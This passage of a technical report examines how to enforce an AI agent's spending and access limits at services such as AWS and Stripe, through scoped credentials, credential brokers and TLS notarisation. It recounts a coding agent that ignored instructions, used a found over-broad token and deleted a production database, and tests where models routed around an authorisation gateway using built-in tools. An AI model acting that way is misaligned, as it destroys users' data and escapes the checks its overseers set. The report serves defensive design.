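| 4 machines at $1 an hour | $4 | $96 | $48 |

With machines at $1 an hour, the agent stays within its daily limit in the worst case. But the shop must also block some uses that the mandate allows, such as running 20 fast machines for 40 minutes at a cost of $400, because it cannot permit them without also letting the same machines run all day.

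AWS counts its EC2 quotas in virtual processors, not machines, so a quota that allows four large machines may allow dozens of small ones. Each region has a separate quota, so an agent that has filled its quota in Virginia can rent more machines in Ohio unless its permissions confine it to one region. Storage and network traffic add costs that these quotas do not limit.

The shop should also give the agent its own account. The shop's live website may need large machines and a high quota, which the agent could also use in a shared account. In a separate account, the shop can keep the agent's quotas low without slowing the website, and an automatic shutdown there cannot take the website down.

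These controls don't help if the agent can change their settings. AWS notes that a project's owner can remove the new spend limit at any time, so the agent must not have the owner's rights. It also must not have permission to request higher quotas or edit its own permissions.

### Permissions that AWS can intersect

Although AWS cannot read the mandate, it can enforce much of it once someone translates the limits into AWS's own permissions. AWS calls a named set of permissions that a program can take on for a while a role. A program asks AWS's Security Token Service (STS) for temporary credentials for the role, and can attach a session policy that narrows them. If *R* is the set of actions the role's policy allows and *S* is the set the session policy allows, the credentials permit

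*E* = *R* ∩ *S*,

meaning only the actions that are in both sets. The session policy can remove permissions but never add any.

Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) uses this feature so that a person's delegation to an agent also applies in AWS. Red Hat's engineers had already built a system in which their own services checked signed delegation tokens. S3, AWS's file storage service, does not accept those tokens, so they added a gateway that exchanges each token for AWS credentials. In their example, Alice can access the engineering and finance departments' files, and she asks an agent called summarizer-tech to read some of them.

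1. The agent sends the gateway a signed token that records Alice's delegation.
2. The gateway checks the token and reads from it that Alice delegated to summarizer-tech.
3. A policy engine, which is a program that evaluates access rules, compares Alice's departments with those the agent may handle. Both lists contain engineering and finance, so the intersection is both departments.
4. The gateway asks STS for temporary credentials and attaches a session policy that allows only the engineering and finance folders.
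5. The agent receives credentials that expire after 15 minutes. AWS lets customers choose a lifetime of up to 12 hours.
6. The agent reads the files directly from S3. If it tries another folder, AWS refuses.

Carol, who has access only to human resources files, then delegates to the same agent. The agent may handle only finance and engineering, so the intersection is empty. The gateway refuses the request without contacting STS, and the agent gets no credentials. This early refusal matters because AWS does not require a session policy. If the gateway responded to an empty intersection by omitting the policy, Carol's agent would get everything the role allows.

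Red Hat describes AWS as a backstop, because a bug in the gateway cannot grant more access than the session policy allows. But the gateway writes the session policy, so if a bug adds the finance folder for somebody who has no right to it, AWS will enforce the mistaken policy. The role's own policy, *R*, still limits access when the gateway fails, as long as the gateway can't edit it or switch to a wider role. The shop should keep the role narrow and not rely on the session policy alone. Red Hat's gateway also holds the master credentials for every service it connects to, so an intruder who took it over would gain more than one agent's access. The gateway is a kind of credential broker that lends the agent a narrower credential instead of making the requests itself.

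KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS announced a similar feature on 1 December 2026. It gives each agent its own identity, "with no more access than the person it's working for". AWS has not yet explained how this will work alongside existing roles.

### Why this works for folders but not for dollars

When the agent requests a file from S3, the request names the file, so AWS can check whether that action on that file is in *R* ∩ *S*, regardless of how many files the agent has already read. A dollar limit, like the daily limit on refunds, depends on a running total, and rented machines keep adding to that total long after the request. AWS's permission policies can check the machine type or region in a request, but not how much the account has spent so far.

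A budget action is meant to connect the two by adding a policy that blocks new machines once costs pass a threshold. The policy takes effect quickly, but AWS checks the threshold against late billing data, so the delay in the overshoot formula remains.

Short-lived credentials do not solve the problem either. When the agent's credentials expire after 15 minutes, it can no longer start or stop machines unless it obtains new ones, but the machines it has already started keep running and costing money. The shop therefore needs a separate program, with its own permission to stop machines, that switches off any machine the agent has left running too long. The program can use each machine's start time, which does not depend on the bill.

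The shop can translate its mandate into three AWS settings. The role's policy allows the agent to start one cheap type of machine in one region, and to stop only machines that carry the agent's label. The quota keeps the total rate below $20.83 an hour. The session policy narrows the role further for each task, such as by letting the agent read only the files that the search rebuild needs. None of these settings contains the $500 figure, so someone has to update them when the mandate changes, as with Stripe's approval rules, and also when AWS changes its prices.

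### A hosting token used beyond its purpose

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept the database at Railway, a company that hosts software. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had found a token with far more access than its task required.

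The agent had been working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, but it ignored these instructions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, traced the deletion to a Railway token that the company had created for routine work on its web domains.

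Railway confirmed the main facts on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API accepted the request as it would have from any other program with that token. Railway later recovered all the data.

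Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens restrict only where they work, so changing the live site's domains might still have required a token that could also delete its data. An AWS policy can also restrict actions, for example by allowing changes to a domain but not the deletion of a disk.

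Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway gave API users the same 48 hours. A similar waiting period would do little to reduce the shop's computing bill, because AWS cannot take back machine hours that the agent has already used.

Temporary credentials would have limited the damage only if the agent had found no stronger credentials. A session policy restricts only the credentials AWS issues for that session, not an old key in a file on the same disk. The shop has to find and revoke any such keys on the agent's machine before it relies on narrow credentials.

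## The CB4A credential broker, which keeps the key from the agent

Some of the shop's limits, such as $200 per order, cannot be set in Stripe or AWS. The most common solution is to put a credential broker in front of the service. The agent sends its requests to the broker, which holds the real key and uses it only for requests within the mandate's limits. Stripe receives an ordinary request with a valid key, so it doesn't have to change anything.

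The idea predates today's AI agents. DelegaTEE, which Matetic and colleagues built in 2018, let people lend out limited use of their accounts on services such as PayPal. The owner gave the password and a set of rules to a program inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the computer's operator cannot read. The borrower sent requests to that program, which blocked any that the rules did not allow. The program logged in as the owner, so PayPal saw only a normal login and not the rules.

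*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a broker for AI agents in useful detail but reports no tests of one. Hartman, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it to the IETF in March 2026 as an informational draft, which does not set a standard. That version expired on 30 September 2026.

### How a request passes through CB4A

CB4A splits the broker into a policy decision point, which decides whether the agent may act, and a credential delivery point, which handles the keys. Neither part performs the other's function. Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund $150 on the $2,400 order.

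1. The agent's software writes a request envelope. It names the agent, the service (Stripe), the action (create a refund), the resource (the original charge) and the permission needed. It also refers to the task, gives a written justification and states how long the credential should last, which is 60 seconds in Hartman's example. The software signs the envelope using a short-lived certificate from SPIRE, an open-source identity service that first checks the machine and the process in which the agent runs.
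2. The decision point checks the certificate, compares the action with its policy and compares the request with the agent's usual behaviour.
3. It assigns the request to an approval tier, which determines whether a person has to agree.
4. If the answer is yes, it signs an approval and sends it to the delivery point. The delivery point fetches the key from an encrypted store and either issues a temporary token to the agent or uses the key on the agent's behalf.
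5. Each step adds an entry to an audit trail.

Hartman treats the envelope as evidence rather than permission. The decision point must ignore the justification, because a misled agent could word it to win approval. When a request needs human approval, however, the reviewer still sees the justification, as with Stripe's approval rules. Hartman's conclusion that no risk remains from such wording therefore seems too optimistic.

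The envelope in the draft also has no field for an amount. Hartman's example is an agent that posts a message to a Slack channel, where only the service, action and channel matter. The shop would have to add the amount and a rule for it. It would also need something to keep running totals, because the decision point is stateless and keeps no count between requests. A version of CapLease's record that counted dollars could supply the totals.

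The approval tiers resemble Stripe's approval rules but give the shop more control. The broker automatically approves low-risk requests that fit the agent's usual pattern. For moderate-risk requests, it notifies a person and denies the request if nobody answers within five minutes or another time limit set by the shop. For destructive or administrative actions, the person must also confirm with a security key or similar device. Hartman worries that reviewers will start approving everything, and proposes limits on the number of requests, forced pauses after a run of approvals, and occasional harmless requests that look suspicious, to test whether reviewers are reading them.

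Separating decisions from keys gives the shop only limited protection if an intruder takes over either part. An intruder in the decision point gets no key but can forge an approval, which makes the delivery point use the key for the intruder. An intruder in the delivery point can copy keys as they pass through its memory. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that brief exposure is unavoidable when the broker creates temporary tokens. In a small deployment, both parts may run on the same machine as the agent, where anyone with administrator rights can reach everything. The shop should at least put the broker on a dedicated machine.

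The audit trail is append-only, so neither part of the broker can edit or delete entries. Each entry includes a hash of earlier ones, which makes later changes detectable. If the log is unavailable, CB4A issues no credentials, so a full disk can stop all refunds until someone fixes it. The log belongs to the shop, so it is better for detecting a forbidden refund than for proving one to an insurer.

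### Proxy, short-lived token or lent key

Hartman describes three ways for the broker to give the agent access. It can act as a proxy, adding the real key to the agent's request, forwarding the request and returning the response. It can use the real key to create a temporary token, as Red Hat's gateway does with AWS, and the agent uses that token to call the service directly. Or it can give the agent the permanent key and schedule the key's revocation for the end of the task.

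| Method | What the agent holds | The $2,000 refund | What someone who takes over the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A token that works only at the broker | The broker refuses it, if it checks the amount | Make requests that the broker permits |
| Minted token | A real credential, for seconds or minutes | Goes through, if the token allows refunds | Anything the token allows, until it expires |
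| Lent key | The permanent key | Goes through | Anything the key allows, until revocation works |

Hartman recommends minted tokens wherever the service supports them, because they avoid the delay and bottleneck of a proxy. This is good advice for reading folders in S3, since AWS can confine a token to particular folders. But minted tokens would not help with refunds. Even if Stripe issued keys that lasted one minute, a key with Stripe's usual permissions would let the agent send refunds of any size during that minute, including one for $2,000.

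With a minted token, the agent can also make a different request from the one the broker approved. It can describe a $150 refund in the envelope, receive a token and then ask Stripe for $2,000. A proxy receives the actual request, so it can compare the amount with the approval. Hartman notes that a proxy can filter requests but does not spell out this comparison. A shop that builds a proxy should make the comparison compulsory. The delivery point would still only be checking that two amounts match, not deciding policy.

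If a service offers only a permanent key, the broker cannot use minting and must choose between the proxy and the lent key. Hartman reserves the lent key for legacy services with no alternative, yet the proxy works with any service. The lent key therefore makes sense only where the agent's software has to call the service directly and nobody can redirect its calls to the proxy. Lending is risky because the agent can do anything the key allows while it has it, and the loan ends only if the service's revocation works. The broker also needs a separate key for each loan, because revoking a shared key would cut off the other programs that use it.

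The proxy suits the shop's refunds, but it delays every request, and if it fails, all refunds stop. The shop must also write code to interpret what the agent is asking Stripe to do.

### How much time a broker adds

The delay is the smallest of these drawbacks. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, measured it for a broker that controls changes to cloud systems. In their design, a separate component reviews the agent's proposal and signs a certificate for one specific change. When the agent requests the change, the broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current, unused and unrevoked, and that it matches the request. The broker also checks that the affected system has not changed since the review. If every check passes, it issues a temporary credential, makes the change and records the outcome.

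He and Yu ran three copies of the broker on AWS and gave it two tasks. One changed a program running on Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, and the other added a firewall rule at AWS. After 100 warm-up runs, they timed 5,000 trials of each configuration, one request at a time. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to the Kubernetes change and 136.9 to the AWS change. In the slowest 1% of trials, it added at least 47 milliseconds to the Kubernetes change and at least 284 to the AWS change.

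| Step | Kubernetes (ms) | AWS (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the certificate and match the request | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reserve the certificate so that nobody can reuse it | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Check the current state of the system | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Mint the temporary credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Write the record | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.20 | 136.90 |

At AWS, checking the system's current state takes 62% of the time and minting credentials takes 34%. On Kubernetes, each takes 43%. One passage in the paper gives 105.2 milliseconds for minting at AWS, but the tables give 46.7, and only that figure fits the total.

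He and Yu used real AWS services for these timings but did not time whole operations from the agent's side. They estimated those times by adding the broker's delay to that of a direct request, which gives about 41 milliseconds for Kubernetes and 222 for AWS.

A refund broker has no credential to mint, but it may have to check with Stripe how much of the order the shop has already refunded, which requires another trip across the network. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, found that a single call to a language model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so a customer would hardly notice the added delay. The delay matters more to companies that make many changes at once. AWS began to refuse credential requests from He and Yu's broker after it reached 240 AWS changes a second.

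### Closing every other route to the service

A broker enforces the mandate only on requests that pass through it. Stripe accepts any request with a valid key, so an agent that finds a second key can bypass the broker, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token that let it delete the database. Hartman describes two ways this can happen. The agent may take a key from another program's settings or memory on the same machine, or reuse an unexpired token that the broker issued for an earlier task.

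An agent can also go around a broker without looking for a key. Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway that checks each action against rules the agent cannot read or change. Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the runtimes kept their own tools for running commands, editing files and using the web, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

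Kodathala offers three defences, in increasing order of strength:

- A program scans the runtime's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with those behind the gateway. It can warn the shop about a bad configuration but cannot stop an action.
- The shop puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out leads through the gateway, with no access to the host's files. A built-in tool may still run, but it can't reach Stripe.
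- The gateway alone holds the keys. The agent refers to a key by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real key after it has approved the request.

Keeping the keys at the gateway is the most important defence at a legacy service, because the key is all that the service checks. This defence fails if another copy of the key exists, but the network restriction still blocks a direct call, so the shop should use both. The shop must also turn on forwarding in aiAuthZ, which is off by default. Without it, the gateway only returns "allow" or "deny" and leaves the runtime to make the call, so a runtime that has the key can ignore a denial.

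He and Yu assume the same condition in their security argument, namely that no agent has lasting credentials and that the target accepts changes only from the broker. Their broker let nothing through in 1,000 tests of each of nine faults and attacks, such as a reused certificate or a request that did not match, but those results depend on the assumption. At AWS, a company can set organisation-wide rules that reject everyone except the broker. Stripe's nearest equivalent is the access policy that limits a key to certain network addresses. If the broker has its own address and every key on the account works only from there, a key that the agent finds is useless on the agent's machine.

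### Whether a check inside a protocol is enough

Many shops will connect their agent to Stripe through MCP, but a check in the MCP server would cover only the requests made through MCP. The agent may have other ways to reach Stripe, such as a direct web request or a different software library. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, therefore rates checks inside a protocol as possible to bypass, and proposes a separate boundary that every action must cross. The boundary converts differently worded requests for the same action into one standard form, then permits, defers or denies the action.

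Fatmi's tests appear to support the claim that nothing can get around this boundary, but only when the program that carries out the actions rejects every call without an approval signed by Faramesh. The program in the tests did so, and direct calls, calls through another library and reused approvals each failed in all 10,000 attempts. Stripe does not require this approval, so an agent with a valid Stripe key could bypass Faramesh as easily as it could bypass a check in an MCP server.

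The results are also hard to reconcile. By Fatmi's definition, the reported coverage of 0.9987 would mean that 13 of every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid approval, but the list of attacks shows none. Fatmi attributes the gap to test probes that never received an approval.

Where the key is held matters more than where the check happens, though Fatmi is right that a check in one protocol does not cover the others. An agent that holds the Stripe key can get past any boundary in front of Stripe, but if an MCP server is the only program that holds the key, the agent cannot avoid the server's check by switching to another protocol. Fatmi comes close to conceding this by assuming that the systems that carry out actions must obey Faramesh's decisions. To achieve this in practice, Fatmi suggests issuing credentials only after a "permit".

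### A lower grade for actions at legacy services

A broker's records can also show how weak the service's check was. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a system mainly for services that can verify signatures. The agent's keys stay in secure hardware, and a person signs the agent's mandate with a passkey, a hardware-backed key that replaces a password. For a service that supports none of this, the authenticator may obtain an ordinary token through a broker. The authenticator never shows the token to the model, and it records the action at assurance level 1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 3.

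The levels describe how well the system protects the agent's keys. At level 0, ordinary software holds the keys, and at level 1, the operating system's key store holds them without separate hardware. Level 2 requires a dedicated security chip, and level 3 requires an enclave that also isolates the agent's code. An agent on a laptop with a security chip would typically reach level 2, but a refund it makes through a plain Stripe key would count as level 1 at most.

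The lower grade does not restrain the agent, because Stripe never receives it, but it could still be useful inside the shop. Ganesan gives the example of a rule requiring level 2 and human approval to publish software. If the shop applied a similar rule to large refunds, its authenticator would have to refuse to make them through a legacy service. An investigator could also see which records are backed only by a bearer credential. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so nobody knows how well this would work in practice.

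### The broker as a target

The main objection to brokers is that they gather valuable keys in one place. Hartman's example is LiteLLM, an open-source library and gateway that gives programs a single interface to many companies' AI models and often holds keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. The tampering exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers used to release two infected versions. The infected code searched each machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

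PyPI, which distributed the software, gives the most reliable figures on scale in its *Incident Report* (2026). Users and automated systems downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Earlier, LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) relayed a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

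The number of victims is less certain, because an automated system may download the same package many times. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company CloudSEK, which describes the figure as a reconstruction that needs independent verification. Hartman cites an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities, but PyPI's report contains no such number.

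The March attack supports the objection only in part. The infected code took whatever credentials it found on a machine, including many that LiteLLM had never held. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) also reported in *Security Update* that customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were not affected, because that package used fixed versions of its components. The attack still shows the risk of using a broker, since one bad component in a program that holds dozens of keys can expose all of them. An enclave like DelegaTEE's would not prevent this, because the bad component would run inside it.

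A second compromise, in October 2026, more closely resembles the failure of a broker. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. The company removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control over all its code.

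The attacker published another infected version on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times and that attempts to use stolen AWS credentials began within four and a half hours of the upload. Lending a permanent key is so risky because of this kind of failure, in which the key keeps working until somebody revokes it, even if the revocation is already planned. The platform also held far more power than it needed, since its agents only had to propose changes to code.

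The shop can make its own broker a less valuable target by leaving Stripe's limits in place behind it. The broker needs a restricted key that can only create refunds and read charges. If the shop tags that key as an agent's and sets approval rules for it, Stripe will still enforce them even when an intruder controls the broker. The rules can be looser than before, because the broker now applies the exact limits. Blocking refunds above $200 and stopping after 20 requests a day would cap losses at $4,000 a day, all of it paid to the shop's own customers.

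Without a broker, the key would sit on the agent's machine, where a model processes messages from strangers. For a shop with one agent, moving the key to a machine that runs little else is a clear gain. The trade-off is less favourable for a company that puts the keys of hundreds of agents into one broker, and worse still for the hosted service Hartman envisages, where one provider would hold many customers' keys.

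### How much the broker has to understand

The other part of the objection is that a proxy must correctly interpret every request it filters. A broker that only checks for amounts above $200 would let through a full refund request that omits the amount. It would also pass on the reason "fraudulent", which affects the shop's block lists. A broker that forwards the agent's requests as written needs a rule for each of these cases.

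It can avoid most of this work by accepting only an order number and an amount, and writing the Stripe request itself. It always includes the amount, chooses a harmless reason and derives the idempotency key from the approval. It refuses everything else, so its author needs to understand only one kind of request, not all of Stripe's API. The shop needs more code like this for each further action it wants to allow.

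This is harder for a cloud account, where an agent may need hundreds of different actions. He and Yu use AWS's own permissions for the limits those can express and a proxy for others, such as the exact port in a firewall rule. If neither can enforce a limit, their broker refuses the action. They acknowledge that the proxy adds complexity and another point of failure.

Simple rules also block legitimate actions. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ on simulated banking tasks with a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients. The gateway stopped all seven calls that served the attacker. It also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks the two models completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so the gateway did not lower the attackers' success rate in this test. A refund broker has less need for such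 a list, because Stripe's refunds go only to the original payment method.

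## Proving what the service said with MPC-TLS, as in the VET system

A broker can stop the $2,000 refund, but its log belongs to the shop, so an insurer has little reason to believe it. Stripe's reply confirming the refund would be better evidence, but the shop can't show that Stripe wrote it. MPC-TLS solves this problem without any change at Stripe. The shop makes its request jointly with a second party, the notary, which can later vouch for the reply.

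### Why a copy of the reply proves nothing

The agent's software connects to Stripe over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts connections to web addresses beginning with "https". When a connection opens, Stripe proves its identity with a digital signature, and the two sides agree on session keys. They use these keys to encrypt everything that follows and to attach an authentication code to each piece, so that the recipient can tell if anyone altered it on the way.

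Both sides of a TLS connection hold the same session keys. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the client can therefore change the server's data afterwards and compute a new authentication code that matches. The shop could change a $150 refund to $2,000 in its recording, or write a reply that Stripe never sent. Stripe's signature doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the opening of the connection. HMAC codes have the same weakness as evidence, because both sides hold the key.

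TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone could have edited. No later calculation can prove the recording is genuine, because the calculation would start from a transcript that the client may have invented, so a witness has to take part while the connection is open.

### How two parties act as one client

MPC-TLS splits each session key between the client and the notary so that neither can use it alone. A toy eight-bit key can illustrate this using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

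| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Client's share | 11011110 |
| Notary's share | 01101100 |
| Session key (XOR of the two shares) | 10110010 |

The client learns nothing about the key from its own share, because each of the 256 possible keys matches some share that the notary might hold. Real keys have at least 128 bits, and the parties create their shares separately instead of splitting an existing key. They use the shares through secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties calculate a result from inputs they keep secret from one another. In one common method, called a garbled circuit, one party encrypts every step of the calculation and the other carries it out without learning the intermediate values.

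Suppose the shop is the client and wants proof of a $150 refund.

1. **Key exchange.** The client picks a secret number *a* and the notary picks a secret number *b*. With *G* a fixed point on an elliptic curve, they send Stripe the sum *aG* + *bG*, which looks like the value an ordinary client would send. Stripe picks its own secret *s*, sends back *sG* with its signature, and computes *s*(*aG* + *bG*). The client computes *a*(*sG*) and the notary *b*(*sG*). These add up to Stripe's result, but neither party knows the sum.
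2. **Key shares.** The client and the notary feed their two results into a joint computation, which gives each of them a share of the session keys.
3. **Request.** The client writes the refund request, including the API key. The parties encrypt it jointly, and the notary doesn't see the text. The client sends the result to Stripe.
4. **Reply.** Stripe encrypts its reply as usual. The client receives it but can't yet read it or compute a valid code for a different one. After the connection has closed and the encrypted reply is fixed, the notary reveals its share of the key that protects Stripe's messages, and the client decrypts the reply.
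5. **Signature.** The notary signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope, in that it fixes its contents without showing them.
6. **Selective disclosure.** The client shows the insurer the amount, the charge and the status of the refund, and keeps the API key and the customer's details hidden. The insurer checks the notary's signature, Stripe's certificate and the match between the disclosed parts and the commitments.

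The client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about a hidden part, for example that an amount is below $200, without revealing anything else about that part.

Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, stress that the server does not have to change anything or give permission. The connection looks like any other to Stripe. The notary learns when the session took place, how long the messages were, how often they went back and forth, and which encryption method the parties used.

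### From Town Crier to TLSNotary's current release

TLSNotary began in 2013 as a proposal on a Bitcoin forum and is now a project of the Ethereum Foundation. TLSNotary (2025) describes the proposal as an attempt to free Bitcoin from "the harassment of the banks". In 2016, Town Crier instead ran the client inside an enclave, which signed what it received. In 2020, DECO showed how a client could use multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about data from an unmodified server, and most later research builds on DECO.

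TLSNotary's developers rebuilt the software from scratch in 2022. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, they have archived the older versions because of a security vulnerability. TLSNotary announced a first beta on 14 November 2026.

TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, although TLS 1.3 appeared in 2018. The project's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. A shop can therefore notarise its traffic with a service only while that service still accepts TLS 1.2.

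TLSNotary sets no fixed maximum message size. According to TLSNotary's *Configuration*, the parties agree on limits for sent and received data before they connect, and the session aborts if either limit is exceeded. Sent data adds a lot of overhead because the parties must jointly encrypt every byte while the server waits. Received data adds little if the client can wait until the connection closes to read it. The developers projected that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, the client would upload about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. At those rates, the client would upload about 35 MB for a refund with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply.

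The time a session takes depends mainly on the network. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports 4.0 seconds for a test session over fibre and 14.9 seconds over cable.

If Stripe's reply to a refund request is longer than the agreed limit, the session aborts after Stripe has already issued the refund, and the shop has no proof of it. The shop can still get that proof within 24 hours by repeating the request with the same idempotency key in a new session with a higher limit. Stripe then returns its saved result, and the notary witnesses it.

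### A faster mode with the notary as a proxy

The term zkTLS often covers both MPC-TLS and designs in which the notary relays the traffic. TLSNotary added a relay mode in 2026, described in *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). The notary forwards and records the encrypted messages between the client and the server but cannot decrypt them. The client has the complete session keys, and after the connection closes, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that they belong to the connection the notary recorded. The client can't change the reply at that point, because the notary already has the encrypted version.

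This is about ten times as fast on real connections, according to TLSNotary (2026), but it adds an assumption about the network. Because the client has the full keys, it could insert a forged reply with help from someone who controls the network path between the notary and Stripe. TLSNotary therefore keeps MPC-TLS as the default and recommends it for financial proofs (*Proxy Mode*).

Another drawback of proxy mode is that Stripe would receive the request from the notary's network address, so a shop that restricts its key to its own server would have to allow the notary's address too. With MPC-TLS, the client connects directly, so the restriction can stay as it is.

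### VET and the agent whose host may be lying

A proof of one reply doesn't show why the agent made the request. An intruder on the shop's server could send Stripe a request for $2,000 and then blame the model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) aims to rule out this kind of substitution. It focuses on trading bots and other agents that people trust to act independently, even though whoever runs the host can change what they do. It cites a report of developers who impersonated their own agents to make money.

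VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) treats the host as the attacker. The host may swap the model, alter its inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and show only the results it likes. VET assumes that the outside services, including the company that runs the model, behave as specified and don't collude with the host. It also assumes that the notary follows the protocol, though the notary may try to learn about the data. VET doesn't guarantee that any result will arrive, because the host can always switch the agent off.

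Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model and tools and specifies how to check the output of each. For a notarised service, the document includes the notary's public key and the exact code that turns the model's text into a web request. A hash of the document is the agent's identifier.

The formal model treats an agent as a language model, called the core, plus a set of tools. At each step the core reads the record so far, *h*, and produces a text *y* and a set of tool calls *T*. A tool *t* takes an input *x* and returns *r* = tool*ₜ*(*x*), which the software adds to the record. The host collects a proof for each step. A verifier checks every proof and then checks that the steps are consistent with one another.

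Grigor and colleagues prove that if every component's proof is sound, the whole trace is sound, but only against attackers that all those proofs can withstand. One weak proof therefore weakens the whole trace. If the shop notarised the model's output but took Stripe's reply from an ordinary log, a dishonest host could forge the log.

For the refund, VET would need two notarised exchanges, one showing whether the model proposed $200 or $2,000 and the other showing what Stripe received. If the model had proposed $200 and Stripe had received a request for $2,000, the trace would fail the consistency check, and the shop would have good reason to suspect the host. If both exchanges showed $2,000, the mistake came from the model or from what it had read. An insurer might well treat the two cases differently.

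### What VET costs

For the measurements, Grigor and colleagues ran an agent's software on Google's cloud with notaries about 5 milliseconds away. They sent 500-byte requests to five models and received 1 KB replies. They also tested conversations of 32 rounds, in which each request repeats everything said so far. Their own notaries accepted 64 KB in each direction per session, while the public notary they tried accepted 4 KB of requests and 16 KB of replies.

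They compared notarised calls with direct calls and with a proxy in an enclave, which makes the request itself and signs the result.

| Model | Direct call (s) | Enclave proxy (s) | Notary, 1st message (s) | Notary, 32nd message (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
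| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues report that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. This holds for the first message, where the ratios run from 1.2 to 1.8. By the 32nd message, the ratio is above three for four of the five models, and almost eight for Ministral 3B. These later ratios are probably too high, because the direct calls were measured only with a short first message, and a direct call with a long history would also take longer. The ratios rise because the requests grow, and MPC-TLS handles sent data least efficiently. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older parts of the conversation to keep requests short.

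The shop's refund requests do not have this problem, because they carry no history. Judging by the first-message figures, each refund would probably take an extra 0.6 to 1.1 seconds if a session with the notary is ready. Setting one up took about 1.5 seconds, but VET hides most of that time by preparing the next session while the current call is running. A simpler version, with one long session for the whole conversation, took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages and could not handle more. Delays would be longer for a shop whose notary is far away.

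Proving the model's calculation itself would take far more computation. Grigor and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 seconds for a neural network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model.

### An enclave instead of a notary

The enclave proxy added between almost nothing and 18% overhead to a direct call, much less than MPC-TLS. But it decrypts everything it handles, including the API key, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. With MPC-TLS, the notary never has the plaintext, so it cannot leak it. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend the enclave proxy for public data, such as market prices, and MPC-TLS for anything secret.

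Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, made the opposite choice and moved its payment checks from a zkTLS proxy to an enclave at AWS, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). The move cut the time for a check from about 30 seconds to less than one. Under the old system, one dishonest operator at Peer could have signed for a payment that never took place. Now the signing key is available only to code that AWS has attested. But the user's login token, which previously went only to the payment service, now goes into the enclave.

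TLSNotary, which discloses its stake in this argument, acknowledges that the move made forged payments harder. But it disputes Peer's claim that privacy is unchanged, because privacy now depends on AWS's signing keys and the isolation of its hardware. It suggests running the notary inside the enclave, where it would still see only encrypted data. When Grigor and colleagues tested this arrangement over 32 rounds, the total time rose from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12%, which seems a small slowdown for making the notary harder to tamper with.

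### A trading agent with a proof for each decision

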